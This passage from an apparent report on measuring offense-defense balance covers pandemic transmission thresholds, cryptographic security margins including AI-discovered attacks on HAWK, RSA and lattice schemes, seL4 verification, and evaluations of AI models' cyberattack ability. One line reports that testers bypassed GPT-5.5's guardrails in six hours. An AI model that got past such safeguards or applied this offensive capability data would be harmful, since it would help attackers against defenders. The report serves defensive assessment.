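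The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, wants to cut the first interval to 100 days. Preparation before an outbreak could help. Shattock's *Building an immune atlas for future pandemic threats* proposes recording in advance how people's immune systems respond to candidate vaccines, because scientists lack such data for many potential threats. But a vaccine that is ready on day 100 still has to be manufactured, shipped and administered.

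In a January 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an RNA biologist whose laboratory contributed to the design of Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine argues that attackers can design and deploy an engineered threat in weeks, while traditional countermeasures can take years. The comparison is a little lopsided because it uses the attackers' best case and a slow case for defenders, but the gap would remain large even with a 100-day vaccine.

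### The threshold

None of these measures has a natural threshold for success. Detection in 20 days is better than in 30, but neither figure shows whether the defense is good enough. Transmission does have a threshold, because an outbreak shrinks when each case causes, on average, fewer than one new case.

Let n be the number of new infections that each case causes when nobody takes precautions and nobody is immune. (Epidemiologists call this the basic reproduction number and write it with an R, but it has nothing to do with the cost ratio R.) If defenses block a share b of transmission, then

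new cases per case = n × (1 − b)

An outbreak shrinks when each case causes fewer than one new infection on average. If each case would cause n new infections without defenses, and defenses block a fraction b of transmission, the average falls to n(1 − b). This is below 1 when b is greater than 1 − 1/n. For example, if each case would cause three new infections, defenses must block more than two thirds of transmission.

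Defenses can combine to shrink an outbreak even if each is too weak to do so alone. Suppose clean air in buildings prevents half of infections, and masks prevent 40 percent of the rest. Then 30 percent of infections (0.5 × 0.6) still occur, so each case causes 0.9 more instead of 3, and the outbreak shrinks. With clean air alone each case would cause 1.5 more, and with masks alone 1.8, so the outbreak would grow either way.

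An outbreak just below the threshold can still be large. If 1,000 people are infected when the defenses start, and each case causes an average of 0.9 more, the outbreak will reach about 10,000 people before it ends. With an average of 0.5, it will reach about 2,000.

The multiplication assumes that the two defenses work independently and everywhere, which they rarely do. Suppose a third of transmission takes place at home, where people wear no masks and have no filters. If each case infects three people on average, one of those infections happens at home, so even perfect protection everywhere else would only just reach the threshold of one new infection per case. The actual result would be somewhat better because a household soon runs out of people to infect, but measurements from offices and schools will still overstate how much the same equipment protects a whole country.

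### Why speed alone may fail

If cases double every four days, they double 25 times in 100 days, which is about 34 million-fold growth if nothing slows it. If 250 people were already infected when scientists identified the pathogen, cases would exceed the world's population by day 100. The epidemic would actually slow as it ran out of people to infect, but by then the vaccine would be too late for most of them.

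Slowing the spread changes this greatly, even when the reduction falls short of the threshold. The table's four-day doubling time assumes that, without defenses, each case causes three new infections, with about six days between one infection and the next.

| Transmission blocked | New cases per case | Change in current cases over 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 34 million times as many |
| 30% | 2.1 | about 120,000 times as many |
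| 50% | 1.5 | about 600 times as many |
| 60% | 1.2 | about 18 times as many |
| 70% | 0.9 | about a fifth as many |

Blocking half of transmission doesn't stop the outbreak, but it slows the spread enough that a 100-day vaccine, which would otherwise come too late, might arrive in time. The outbreak resumes its old speed if people take off their masks before then. If more than two thirds of transmission is blocked, the vaccine's timing matters much less. A government that reports only how quickly it can make a vaccine therefore leaves out the share of transmission it can block, which determines whether the vaccine will be quick enough.

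### How far the threshold depends on the pathogen

Countries unintentionally tested the threshold in 2020 when they imposed pandemic restrictions. Each case of seasonal flu causes roughly 1.3 new infections, so blocking about 23 percent of transmission is enough to make cases decline. Flu almost vanished under the restrictions, and scientists have not confirmed a case of one of its main lineages since March 2020. The same restrictions failed to stop Covid-19 in most countries because each case initially caused around three new infections. Among people with no immunity, each measles case causes 12 or more new infections, so stopping its spread would require blocking at least about 92 percent of transmission.

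A claim that defenses have passed the threshold therefore needs to name the most contagious pathogen they can hold. Defenses that block a share b of transmission can hold any pathogen with n below 1/(1 − b):

| Transmission blocked | Highest n that defenses can hold |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 |
| 75% | 4 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 95% | 20 |

The attacker's cost in the Linux example followed the same formula, and here too the last few percent bring most of the gain. Reporting the right-hand column would give defenders a figure directly relevant to future attackers, because they could compare it with the worst pathogen that biologists think possible, though what that pathogen is remains uncertain.

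The formula does not cover some attacks. Anthrax hardly ever spreads from person to person, so n is close to zero, but the anthrax letters sent through the US mail in 2001 still killed five people. RAND's *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (2025) includes a scenario with a pathogen that "replicates and persists in the environment". People would keep catching it from their surroundings even if no patient infected anyone else.

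### Which side is favored now

Bengio and colleagues warn that AI may tilt biology further toward offense. Their source for offense's current advantage is *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology*, an August 2025 RAND paper by Aveggio and colleagues. According to Turner, the paper identifies five asymmetries, four of which favor the attacker. Pathogens spread faster than vaccines, they cost less to make than to defend against, the attacker picks the pathogen and the place, and the attacker can fail repeatedly while the defender must succeed every time. Only access to money, equipment and knowledge favors the defender, and that advantage may shrink as biotechnology becomes cheaper.

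Four to one is a count of arguments, not a measurement, and one of the five could outweigh the other four. The study doesn't give a ratio. Turner roughly estimates that synthesizing a pathogen costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, while vaccines, stockpiles and response teams cost billions. If synthesis cost $500,000 and defense cost $5 billion, R would be 0.0001.

That ratio understates the defense's position. The $500,000 leaves out failed attempts, skilled staff and the risk of prison, while the $5 billion also buys protection against natural epidemics. The argument about repeated failure also weakens if flagged DNA orders lead to police investigations. Even if these corrections raised R a hundredfold, it would be only 0.01. The conclusion that offense is ahead seems right for a capable attacker, though nobody has measured by how much.

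### Defenses that work against many pathogens

The case for optimism is that some defenses don't have to be tailored to a specific pathogen. A vaccine usually has to match its pathogen, but a filter removes particles from the air whatever genes they carry. If such defenses blocked enough transmission, the attacker's choice among 1,500 pathogens and their variants would matter far less, and so would the speed of vaccine development. According to *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks attackers have an advantage but that future technology could conceivably reverse it.

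Medicines might eventually do something similar. ARIA, a British agency that funds high-risk research, has a £57 million program to develop a drug that protects against any respiratory virus. Highfield (2026) reports in *How Science Works* that part of the program studies people who seem to have resisted Covid-19, but that it is hard to prove someone fought off an infection when every test came back negative.

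Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, object that AI helps attackers faster than it helps these defenses. Design software can improve in months, whereas contractors have to install filters building by building. The objection is strong for the next few years but weaker in the long run, because better design software doesn't make an installed filter stop working. An attacker would need a pathogen that is more contagious or that spreads by another route, and biologists don't know how hard that would be to make.

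Cost and habit are harder to overcome. The restrictions that nearly eliminated flu included closing schools and borders, and no country could have kept them up for decades. Cleaning the air requires much less of people and also prevents ordinary illness, so the savings could cover part of its cost. Masks work only while people wear them, so a stockpile gives no protection until it is handed out.

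Evidence on these defenses is thin, but it would be fairly easy to collect, unlike evidence on attacks, because millions of people catch colds and flu every winter. Researchers could install air-cleaning equipment in all the schools, offices and buses of some randomly chosen towns and compare infections with those in similar towns without it. Equipping single buildings would be less informative, since people also catch infections elsewhere. A few winters of such trials could show how much transmission clean air blocks in practice, at least for viruses already in circulation. The results would not cover pathogens that spread by touch or through food, which an attacker could choose instead.

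## Security margins and mathematical proofs

Cryptographers can say how much work the best known attack on a code requires, whereas biologists don't know how contagious the worst possible pathogen would be. For well-designed codes, that work is far more than anyone could do, so encryption is the strongest case so far of a measured advantage for defenders. But each measurement holds only until someone finds a better attack, as AI systems did for several codes in the second half of 2026.

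### What a security level means

A security level of 128 bits means that the best known attack needs about 2^128 (3.4 × 10^38) steps. In the simplest case, each step is one guess at the secret key. The world's Bitcoin-mining machines together perform roughly 10^21 similar calculations per second. If they all guessed at one key instead, they would need about 11 billion years to try every possibility.

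The security margin is the gap between the work the best known attack requires and the most work any attacker can do. Those machines could make about 2^95 guesses in a year. If no attacker can do more than that, a 128-bit code has a margin of 33 bits. Each bit doubles the attacker's work, so a thousandfold improvement in computers removes only about ten bits (2^10 is 1,024).

| Change in the attacker's favor | Bits lost | Margin left |
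|---|---|---|
| Computers become 1,000 times cheaper | 10 | 23 |
| Computers become a million times cheaper | 20 | 13 |
| The same, and the budget grows 1,000-fold | 30 | 3 |
| A new method needs only the square root of the steps | 64 | None |

Defenders can regain ten bits with little extra computing. AES, the standard cipher for files and web traffic, takes about 40 percent more computing with a 256-bit key than with a 128-bit one, but the longer key multiplies the number of guesses by 2^128. Adding margin takes more computing in RSA, an older system that relies on the difficulty of factoring, or finding which two primes were multiplied together. Doubling an RSA key from 1,024 to 2,048 bits makes signing roughly eight times slower. NIST estimates that it also raises the security level from 80 bits to 112, which makes an attack about four billion times harder. Longer keys pass Nitze's test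 of cost at the margin by far more than any other defense in this report.

The last row of the table shows the main danger. Codes like RSA rest on "assumed hardness", as *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) calls it. Nobody has found a fast way to factor large numbers, but there is no proof that none exists.

### When someone finds a better method

SIKE was a candidate standard for cryptography that resists quantum computers, which could break RSA if anyone built a large enough one. Its basic design dated from 2011, and NIST advanced it to the fourth round of its selection process in July 2022. Within weeks, the cryptographers Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke the smallest version in about an hour on one core of an ordinary processor. That version was supposed to be as hard to break as 128-bit AES. An hour on one core is around 2^43 basic operations, so it had always had about 85 fewer bits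 of security than claimed.

A longer key would not have protected SIKE. Breaking the largest version took only about 20 times as long as breaking the smallest, though it should have been about 2^128 times as hard. The attack's main idea came from a 1997 theorem, which predates SIKE.

In July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview found a less drastic weakness in HAWK, another candidate, designed for digital signatures. The Hacker News (2026) gives estimates of the work an attacker would need. The figures for HAWK's two larger versions are in gates, the elementary operations of a circuit.

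| Version | Before | After | Bits lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 (for testing) | 2^64 | 2^38 | 26 |
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | 2^108 | 42 |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | 2^182 | 106 |

Cheaper computing lowers the security of every version by the same number of bits, but this idea lowered it most for the largest version. The two larger versions are still impractical to attack, but HAWK-512 fell well below NIST's benchmark for its lowest security category, about 2^143 gates. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, according to *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026). Mythos Preview needed about 60 hours and around $100,000 of computing to find the attack. HAWK's designers confirmed the finding and withdrew the scheme.

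*Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (2026) predicts that AI agents will end security that depends on a scarcity of human attention. HAWK had this kind of security, since few people had the skill and time to attack it. The same agents can also examine candidate schemes before anyone relies on them. Schneier (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis*, describes CryptanalysisBench, a set of tests that its developers intend partly for this purpose.

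### The slow decline of RSA

RSA's margin has shrunk gradually enough for standards bodies to react. In September 2026, a team at the AI company Cognition factored a 260-digit challenge number for roughly $400,000, and another team factored a larger one 16 days later. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) notes that both teams used the established method unchanged and that AI contributed only engineering. It estimates that factoring a 1,024-bit key would now cost $30 million, while 2,048-bit keys remain about 10^11 times beyond the reach of ordinary computers.

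In November, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with outside cryptographers, made 1,024-bit RSA easier to attack. WATTBA's *DeepMind* (2026) and Antipov's *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (2026) distinguish what the team measured from what it calculated.

| Result for 1,024-bit RSA | Improvement | Equivalent in bits | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forging a signature in a laboratory simulation | 3.5 times | 1.8 | Measured |
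| Forging a signature in a harder case | About 1,600 times | 10.6 | Calculated |
| Factoring each extra key in a large batch | About 30 times | 4.9 | Calculated |

The measured gain came mainly from better code and organization. The forgery took the equivalent of 391 years on one processor core, while factoring the same key would take an estimated 500,000 to a million years. An attacker with enough access to the signing device could therefore forge a signature with less than a thousandth of the computation needed to factor the key. Judging the security of signatures by the difficulty of factoring would have overestimated their margin by at least ten bits.

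None of this threatens 2,048-bit keys. NIST stopped allowing new signatures with 1,024-bit keys years ago, before anyone could factor one, so in this case defenders got useful warning from the measurement.

The warning about quantum computers has been less steady. Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* reports that in 2012 researchers thought breaking a 2,048-bit key would take a billion qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. By 2019 the estimate was 20 million, and Google later cut it to about one million. Physics World puts it at 100,000 in February 2026 and 10,000 in a later result from the company Oratomic. A machine with fewer qubits may need to run for longer, so the cost of an attack hasn't necessarily fallen 100,000-fold. These reductions came from better methods, so a forecast based only on hardware growth would have missed them.

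### The lattice results of November 2026

A lattice is a regular grid of points. Finding the grid point nearest to a given location is easy in two dimensions but seems extremely hard in hundreds of dimensions. NIST's main replacements for RSA rely on problems of this kind. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA is used to sign software and certificates. Both use structured lattices, whose repeating pattern makes the schemes faster but might help an attacker.

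On November 30, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by an internal Claude model, that exploits this pattern. Its running time grows much more slowly with n, the size of each repeating block, than that of earlier attacks. That doesn't make it faster at the sizes people use. Suppose, for illustration, that an old attack takes 2^n steps and a new one takes 2^(40 × (log₂ n)²).

| n | Old attack | New attack |
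|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^256 | 2^2,560 |
| 1,024 | 2^1,024 | 2^4,000 |
| 4,096 | 2^4,096 | 2^5,760 |
| 8,192 | 2^8,192 | 2^6,760 |

The new attack takes less computation only in the last row. It would take less at 256, the block size in ML-KEM and ML-DSA, only if its factor of 40 fell below 4.

Anthropic had shared its results two weeks earlier with members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 experts from universities including MIT and Stanford. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that the attack would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against even the smallest versions of the two standards. Earlier attacks need vastly less computation and are already far from feasible. The standards also reach higher security levels by adding blocks rather than enlarging them, and the computation the attack needs rises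 steeply with the number of blocks.

CIRG therefore advised people to keep moving to the new standards. It also thought it reasonable to expect improvements to the attack in the near future, and said the key question was whether these would make the actual standards easier to break.

The security levels of ML-KEM and ML-DSA did not change, because they depend on the known attack that takes the fewest resources, and the new attack takes more. The result did lower experts' confidence, which a security level in bits doesn't measure. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a Reuters report that Anthropic said the result had lowered its "long-term confidence" in both standards. In *Now It Can Be Told* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that if the result was correct, the underlying problems could no longer count as hard for quantum computers in theory.

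### Reasons for confidence and doubt

NIST (2026) said on December 3 that it had assessed Anthropic's results and "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises organizations that already use those standards to do nothing for now, because a mistake made while changing keys in a hurry is the greater danger. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, finds the episode reassuring because it shows that AI companies are attacking ML-KEM and ML-DSA and that Anthropic's results were the best they had found.

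A failed search is reassuring only if it had a good chance of succeeding. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a practical attack on ML-KEM exists, and that an AI search would find it 60 percent of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance that an attack exists falls to about 4 percent. If the search would find it only 10 percent of the time, that chance falls only to about 9 percent. CIRG has asked AI companies to publish the information needed for this calculation, including what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they put into each. Anthropic reported finding no better attack with ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. CIRG considers this meaningful evidence for the security of unstructured lattices.

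Mathematical proofs don't settle whether a code is secure, because they usually show only that breaking it is at least as hard as solving some other problem. The cr.yp.to blog (2026) criticizes a well-known 2012 proof about structured lattices, arguing that no expert today would advocate relying on the problem the proof starts from. Broader assumptions can fail too. CIRG mentions recent, slightly faster attacks on structured lattices that use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about the minimum time computers need to solve certain logic puzzles.

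Published security levels also leave out secret attacks. In the 1970s, IBM and the US National Security Agency (NSA) knew of a way to attack ciphers, but academics didn't publish it until around 1990. On December 2, 2026, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The agencies said these posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026).

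The agencies didn't say which systems were affected. Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, inferred from NSA's advice that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the web, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that Schneier heard from a reliable source that one such curve was broken, but cautioned that cryptographers use the word differently from most people. They call a code broken if any attack takes less work than its stated security level implies. A curve whose security dropped from 128 bits to 110 would count as broken even though the attack would still be impractical.

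Soghoian notes that NIST's statement doesn't seem to cover these private findings. He also cites a December 6 Reuters report that the NSA had shut down the companies' AI research on cryptography and wanted to see any future findings first. If that continues, outsiders will hear less about both failed and successful attacks, and published margins will become harder to trust.

CIRG's advice allows for a margin vanishing. It encourages hybrids, which combine two codes based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both. If each code has a 5 percent chance of failing within a decade and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.25 percent. CIRG also wants systems in which engineers can replace a code quickly, which NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) calls crypto agility. An organization could measure its agility by timing a practice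 replacement. But replacing a code doesn't protect messages that an attacker has already recorded, so a medical record that must stay private for 30 years needs a code that will hold that long.

### What the seL4 proof covers

Even an unbreakable code can be useless if the program that runs it has an ordinary bug. For some programs, mathematicians can rule out such bugs. They write an exact description of what the program should do, called a specification, and prove that the program follows it for every possible input. A separate program, the proof checker, then verifies each step of the proof.

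The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a proof that the C code programmers write for it always follows its specification. That code is therefore free of whole classes of flaw, including writing past the end of a block of memory, a common source of exploits in other kernels. Later proofs showed that seL4 can stop programs from reading or changing each other's data without permission, and that the compiled kernel matches the C code on certain processors.

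The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof was about 200,000 lines long. Writing the kernel took roughly two person-years and proving it took about 20, some of which went into reusable tools. The proof uncovered 144 defects that earlier testing had missed.

The proof assumes that the hardware behaves as its manual describes, and the 2009 proof also assumed that the startup code and some low-level code were correct. The specification also has to describe what people want. Users can still choose weak passwords or give a malicious program permission to read their files, and a web server running on seL4 can have flaws of its own. In 2018, researchers revealed Meltdown, a flaw in many processors that let programs read protected memory. A proof about a kernel's code that assumes the processor works correctly can't rule out an attack like that.

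Experience with other verified software suggests that the remaining flaws are in the assumptions. In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems, which run on many machines at once, and found 16 bugs, all in the specifications, the verification tools or the unproved code that connected the systems to the outside world.

### Cheaper proofs

At seL4's rate, verifying the roughly 40 million lines of Linux would take about 92,000 person-years, or nearly $14 billion at $150,000 per person-year. This estimate is crude because much of Linux was never designed to be formally verified and its developers change it every day. If AI made the work a hundred times cheaper, it would still cost about $140 million, over a hundred times what OpenAI spent searching the kernel for flaws.

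AI is well suited to this work because the checker rejects faulty proofs, so nobody has to trust the model. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc and colleagues, 2025) gave AI models specifications and asked for programs with proofs. Success rates were 82 percent in Dafny (a language that automates much of the proving), 44 percent in a version of Rust and 27 percent in Lean. On a Dafny task that required only the proofs, the best result had risen from 68 to 96 percent in about a year.

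Most of those programs were short, so the results are weak evidence about operating systems. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) tested a small AI model on 660 theorems from the seL4 project itself, and the model proved about half. Much stronger models now exist. Anthropic's lattice papers came with computer-checked proofs, so AI can already produce such proofs for difficult new mathematics. The effort needed to write proofs about programs will probably keep falling quickly.

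Writing the right specification may then become the main difficulty. Suppose a programmer wants a program that sorts a list, but specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies that specification, and an AI system could prove that it does. A person still has to notice that the specification should also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

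### How the two measures do on the five tests

A security level is an estimate of how hard a problem is to solve, and a better attack may prove it wrong. A program proof rules out a class of flaw as long as its assumptions hold. A program that runs ML-KEM needs both kinds of assurance. Engineers can prove that the program carries out ML-KEM exactly as NIST specifies, but if someone found a practical attack on ML-KEM itself, that proof would still be valid and would not protect the program's users.

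| Test | Security level | Program proof |
|---|---|---|
| One clear meaning | Pass, if people state which attacks they counted | Pass, for a stated specification |
| Covers the weakest targets | Fail | Fail |
| Reflects attackers who adapt | Only for attacks on the code itself | Pass, within the assumptions |
| Hard to improve without improving security | Mostly, if attacks are public | Only if outsiders review the specification |
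| Bears on stronger future attackers | Pass for faster computers, fail for better methods | Pass, within the assumptions |

Program proofs do better on the last test than any other measure, because a better search tool can't help an attacker find flaws that the proof has ruled out. In the Linux example, a new model could expose hundreds of deeper flaws overnight. An attacker using a stronger model against seL4 would have to look for mistakes in the proof's assumptions, which are much shorter than a large system's code and easier for people to review.

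Security margins and proofs each describe a single cipher or program, so they don't show how exposed the weakest targets are. Old devices still use 1,024-bit RSA, and nearly all the software in a typical hospital or town hall has no mathematical proof. An attacker who can't break a hospital's encryption or its kernel can still send a nurse a fake login page.

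## Whether a measured advantage can be expected to last

Security margins and program proofs give a reason to expect that stronger attackers will gain little. Most other measures show only how defenders did against the attackers they faced, with the tools those attackers had. Concluding from these measures that defenders will stay ahead requires predicting how attackers will change their plans after studying the defenses.

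### What past attacks leave out

Attackers start with the easiest way in. Once defenders close it, attackers move on to the next easiest, as Böhme (2024) argues in *Guarantees in Security*. The record of attacks therefore mostly shows what used to be easy. Repeated attempts by skilled people to achieve the same goal are more informative. For several years, hackers needed only a few weeks to remove Apple's restrictions from each new iPhone. By 2022, they needed eight more months of work after gaining access to the phone's kernel memory, which had once been enough. That is good evidence of hardening, though only for one product and one goal.

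The best attackers also have reason to hide what they can do. An exploit may stop working once somebody notices it, and Mozilla has counted on this to discourage even the richest attackers from using such an expensive asset casually. An intelligence agency with 12 exploits might use one a year and rely on stolen passwords the rest of the time. Investigators would then see one of the 12 each year, and probably not the best one. Known attacks therefore give only a lower bound on what the strongest attackers can do.

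Quiet can also come from attackers who could succeed but don't try. Murphy and Stone attribute much of the calm at poorly defended firms to a shortage of skilled attackers and the fear of punishment. The expected number of catastrophes a year is

able groups × attempts per group per year × chance of success

Suppose four groups could cause a catastrophe, each tries on average once in 100 years, and nine attempts in ten succeed. The defense is nearly worthless, but the expected number of catastrophes is only 0.036 a year, so there is a 70 percent chance of a decade without one. If AI gives the same ability to 400 groups that each try equally often, the expected number rises to 3.6 a year, although the defense still stops one attempt in ten.

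Deterrence may weaken at the same time. Murphy and Stone note that investigators have often identified attackers by human traces, such as how an attacker designs exploits or reuses malware. Attacks written by AI may contain fewer of these traces.

Decoys could help distinguish a strong defense from a lack of interest among attackers. Defenders would set up many fake targets and give only half of them the new defense. If attackers break into the unprotected half but fail to break into the rest, the defense stopped them. If nobody attacks either half, the absence of break-ins is not evidence that the defense works.

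### When a measure becomes a target

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once a government uses it for control. A security metric can likewise become unreliable once money or permission depends on it, even if nobody cheats.

Suppose a regulator approves any network on which at most two of 50 red-team attempts succeed. A network that attackers would enter in 10 percent of attempts has an 11 percent chance of passing. If a company tries out 20 equally weak designs, there is a 91 percent chance that at least one will pass, and the company will submit that one. The attackers' reported success rate is then at most 4 percent, although the true rate is 10 percent. The regulator can catch this by testing the chosen design again with attackers the company hasn't seen.

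Böhme argues that a good benchmark score doesn't show that a defense works elsewhere. The score was better evidence before people designed defenses to do well on the benchmark.

### What observation can settle

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, gives a deeper reason to doubt that a measured advantage will last. Calling a system secure means predicting that bad outcomes won't happen, and nobody can observe the whole future. Any number of years without a successful attack therefore can't prove that a system is secure, although a single successful attack would prove it insecure.

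| Claim | After a successful attack | After years without one |
|---|---|---|
| "This system is secure" | Refuted | Still open |
| "This system is insecure" | Confirmed | Still open |

A prediction of eventual disaster that gives no date can be proved right but never wrong. Herley's main worry is that if no observation can refute the claim that a precaution is necessary, defenders will keep adding precautions and never find grounds to drop one. Herley had used a six-character lowercase password at a large online retailer for 15 years without incident. Those years neither show that the password is safe nor refute the advice to choose a longer one, since a thief could guess it tomorrow.

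Comparing people who use a defense with people who don't may not show whether the defense works. Passengers on ships with lifeboats fare no better than passengers on ships without them until a ship sinks. If an attack hits one user in a million each year, researchers might have to follow millions of people for several years to detect any benefit.

Spring, Moore and Pym (2017) reject this way of judging evidence in *Practicing a Science of Security*. They were answering a later paper by Herley and Paul van Oorschot, but their objection applies here too. They argue that philosophers of science long ago moved beyond the idea that science advances by refuting statements. Meteorologists can't create hurricanes to study, but they learn from careful observation, and security researchers can learn from case studies, natural experiments and trials.

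Evidence can make a claim much more likely without settling it, and that is a fair answer to anyone who demands proof. But attackers, unlike hurricanes, can respond to a published forecast, so publishing a pattern in their behavior can end it.

Böhme's reply is better: accept that no defense is final, and keep attacking the defenses we have. After each successful attack, defenders repair both the system and the method that missed the flaw. For example, the proof that seL4 keeps programs' data confidential dates from 2013 and didn't cover timing. About four years later, the Spectre attack showed that a program could infer secrets from small timing differences. Under Böhme's approach, the researchers would extend the proof to cover timing, then attack again. A claim that has survived many such rounds deserves more trust than one that nobody has seriously tested.

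Learning from failures works well for browser bugs, where a failure does little damage. Pandemics are too destructive to learn about this way, so defenders depend on red teams and harmless stand-ins, which may not include the attack that matters.

### How little quiet years prove

Statistics can show how much evidence a quiet period provides. If catastrophes happen at random at a constant rate of λ a year, the chance of none in T years is e^(−λT). The 95 percent upper bound follows as it did for a red team that never gets in, with years in place of attempts:

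λ ≈ 3/T

| Quiet years | Upper bound on the yearly rate | Catastrophes this allows in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 30 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 3 |
| 30 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 300 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

Even if attackers and defenders never change, ten years without a catastrophe are consistent with a rate as high as 0.3 a year, or three in the next decade. Lowering that upper bound to one a century would require about 300 years without a catastrophe.

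The bound is close to a worst case, so it makes a poor forecast. After T quiet years, someone who considered every rate equally likely beforehand would put the chance of t more at T/(T + t). After ten quiet years, the chance is 91 percent for one more but 50 percent for ten more.

People draw conclusions from periods as short as roughly two months. Epoch AI described skeptics who thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger of Mythos Preview, partly because GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of tests and no cyber catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. But two months without a catastrophe is compatible with a rate of up to 18 a year. According to Axios, OpenAI had also put strict guardrails on the public version of GPT-5.5, so the lack of a catastrophe may have had little to do with how well anyone had defended their networks. The skeptics could still have been right about Mythos Preview, but the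 lack of a catastrophe was weak evidence for their view.

Rising AI capability makes the inference weaker still, because most of the quiet years come from a time when attackers had worse tools. If the rate of catastrophes doubles every year, about half of the total risk in a quiet decade falls in its last year. The quiet decade is then consistent with a rate of up to 1.5 catastrophes per year in the tenth year and 3 in the eleventh. A single quiet year gives the same upper bound of 3 if conditions stay constant, so when the rate doubles annually, ten or even a hundred quiet years are no stronger evidence of safety in the next year than one quiet year under constant conditions.

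Assuming that attack capability grows smoothly may be too optimistic. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time to defeat the simulated network Zero Energy, but GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run.

### Claims that name the attacker

According to Herley, a claim becomes testable if it states definite conditions under which people could see it fail. "Given a sufficiently motivated attacker" is too vague, because after any failed attack someone can reply that the attacker wasn't motivated enough.

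A definite claim would state the attacker's tools, budget, starting access and goal, and an expiry date. One such claim is that, until June 2027, an attacker with a model no better than GPT-6.2 Astra, $10,000 of computing and no inside help will get into these networks less than 1 percent of the time. A few early break-ins would be enough to refute it. Supporting it with 95 percent confidence would take a red team about 300 independent attempts without a success, costing up to $3 million.

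A claim that a system is secure against a particular model can stay true after it stops being useful. Zero Energy is presumably as secure against GPT-5.6 Sol as it ever was, but attackers will use something better.

The conditions are hard to write because capability isn't a single quantity. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, with earlier closed models. GLM-5.2 did about as well on short tasks as the best models from four months before, but on a long simulated attack it only matched a model almost seven months older.

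A budget in dollars is just as unreliable. One long attack run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. At those prices, $10,000 buys about 118 runs with Opus or 8,400 with DeepSeek. DeepSeek was weaker on that attack, but a network that has survived 118 strong attempts might still fall to one of 8,400 weaker ones.

### Lead time

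A conditional claim is useful for the future only if the attacker it describes is stronger than today's real ones. AI developers can make such tests possible by giving defenders a new model first. IAPS calls Project Glasswing, which did this with Mythos Preview, a differential access program. Defenders can try attacks that few others can mount yet, and they have some time to repair what they find:

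lead time = date attackers can use the capability − date defenders could

The lead protects a system only if

lead time > time to find the flaws + time to write repairs + time to install them

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic estimated that its lead with Mythos Preview would last six to 18 months. Within about a month, GPT-5.5 was nearly as good. OpenAI gave less restricted versions only to vetted defenders, but the public version relied on guardrails that testers had bypassed in six hours. For attackers who could bypass them too, the lead may have lasted about a month.

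Freely downloadable models took longer. In July, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, still looked far behind in a joint British and American test, presented in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that the model scored 32.2 percent overall, against an average of 76.2 percent for leading US models.

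Moonshot released a stronger version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October and its weights in November. The company said it had cut hacking data before releasing the weights, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) then found that the model did about as well as Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Neither model completed the hardest network, but Kimi K3.1 Pro still had considerable hacking skill after the cuts.

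Epoch AI rated Mythos 5 only modestly better than Mythos Preview on cyber benchmarks, so roughly seven months passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of an open-weight model of about the same ability. Anthropic overestimated how long a rival company would take to catch up, but the lower end of its estimate was about right for open-weight models. Other measurements of the gap are similar. AISI put it at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives six to seven months for GLM-5.3.

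### Whether the lead was long enough

A month is enough for some defenders, while others need more than seven. These example times are illustrative but consistent with the repair data from 2025 and 2026.

| Defender | Find | Write repair | Install | Total | 30-day lead | 210-day lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser maker with automatic updates | 14 days | 7 days | 7 days | 28 days | Just enough | Enough |
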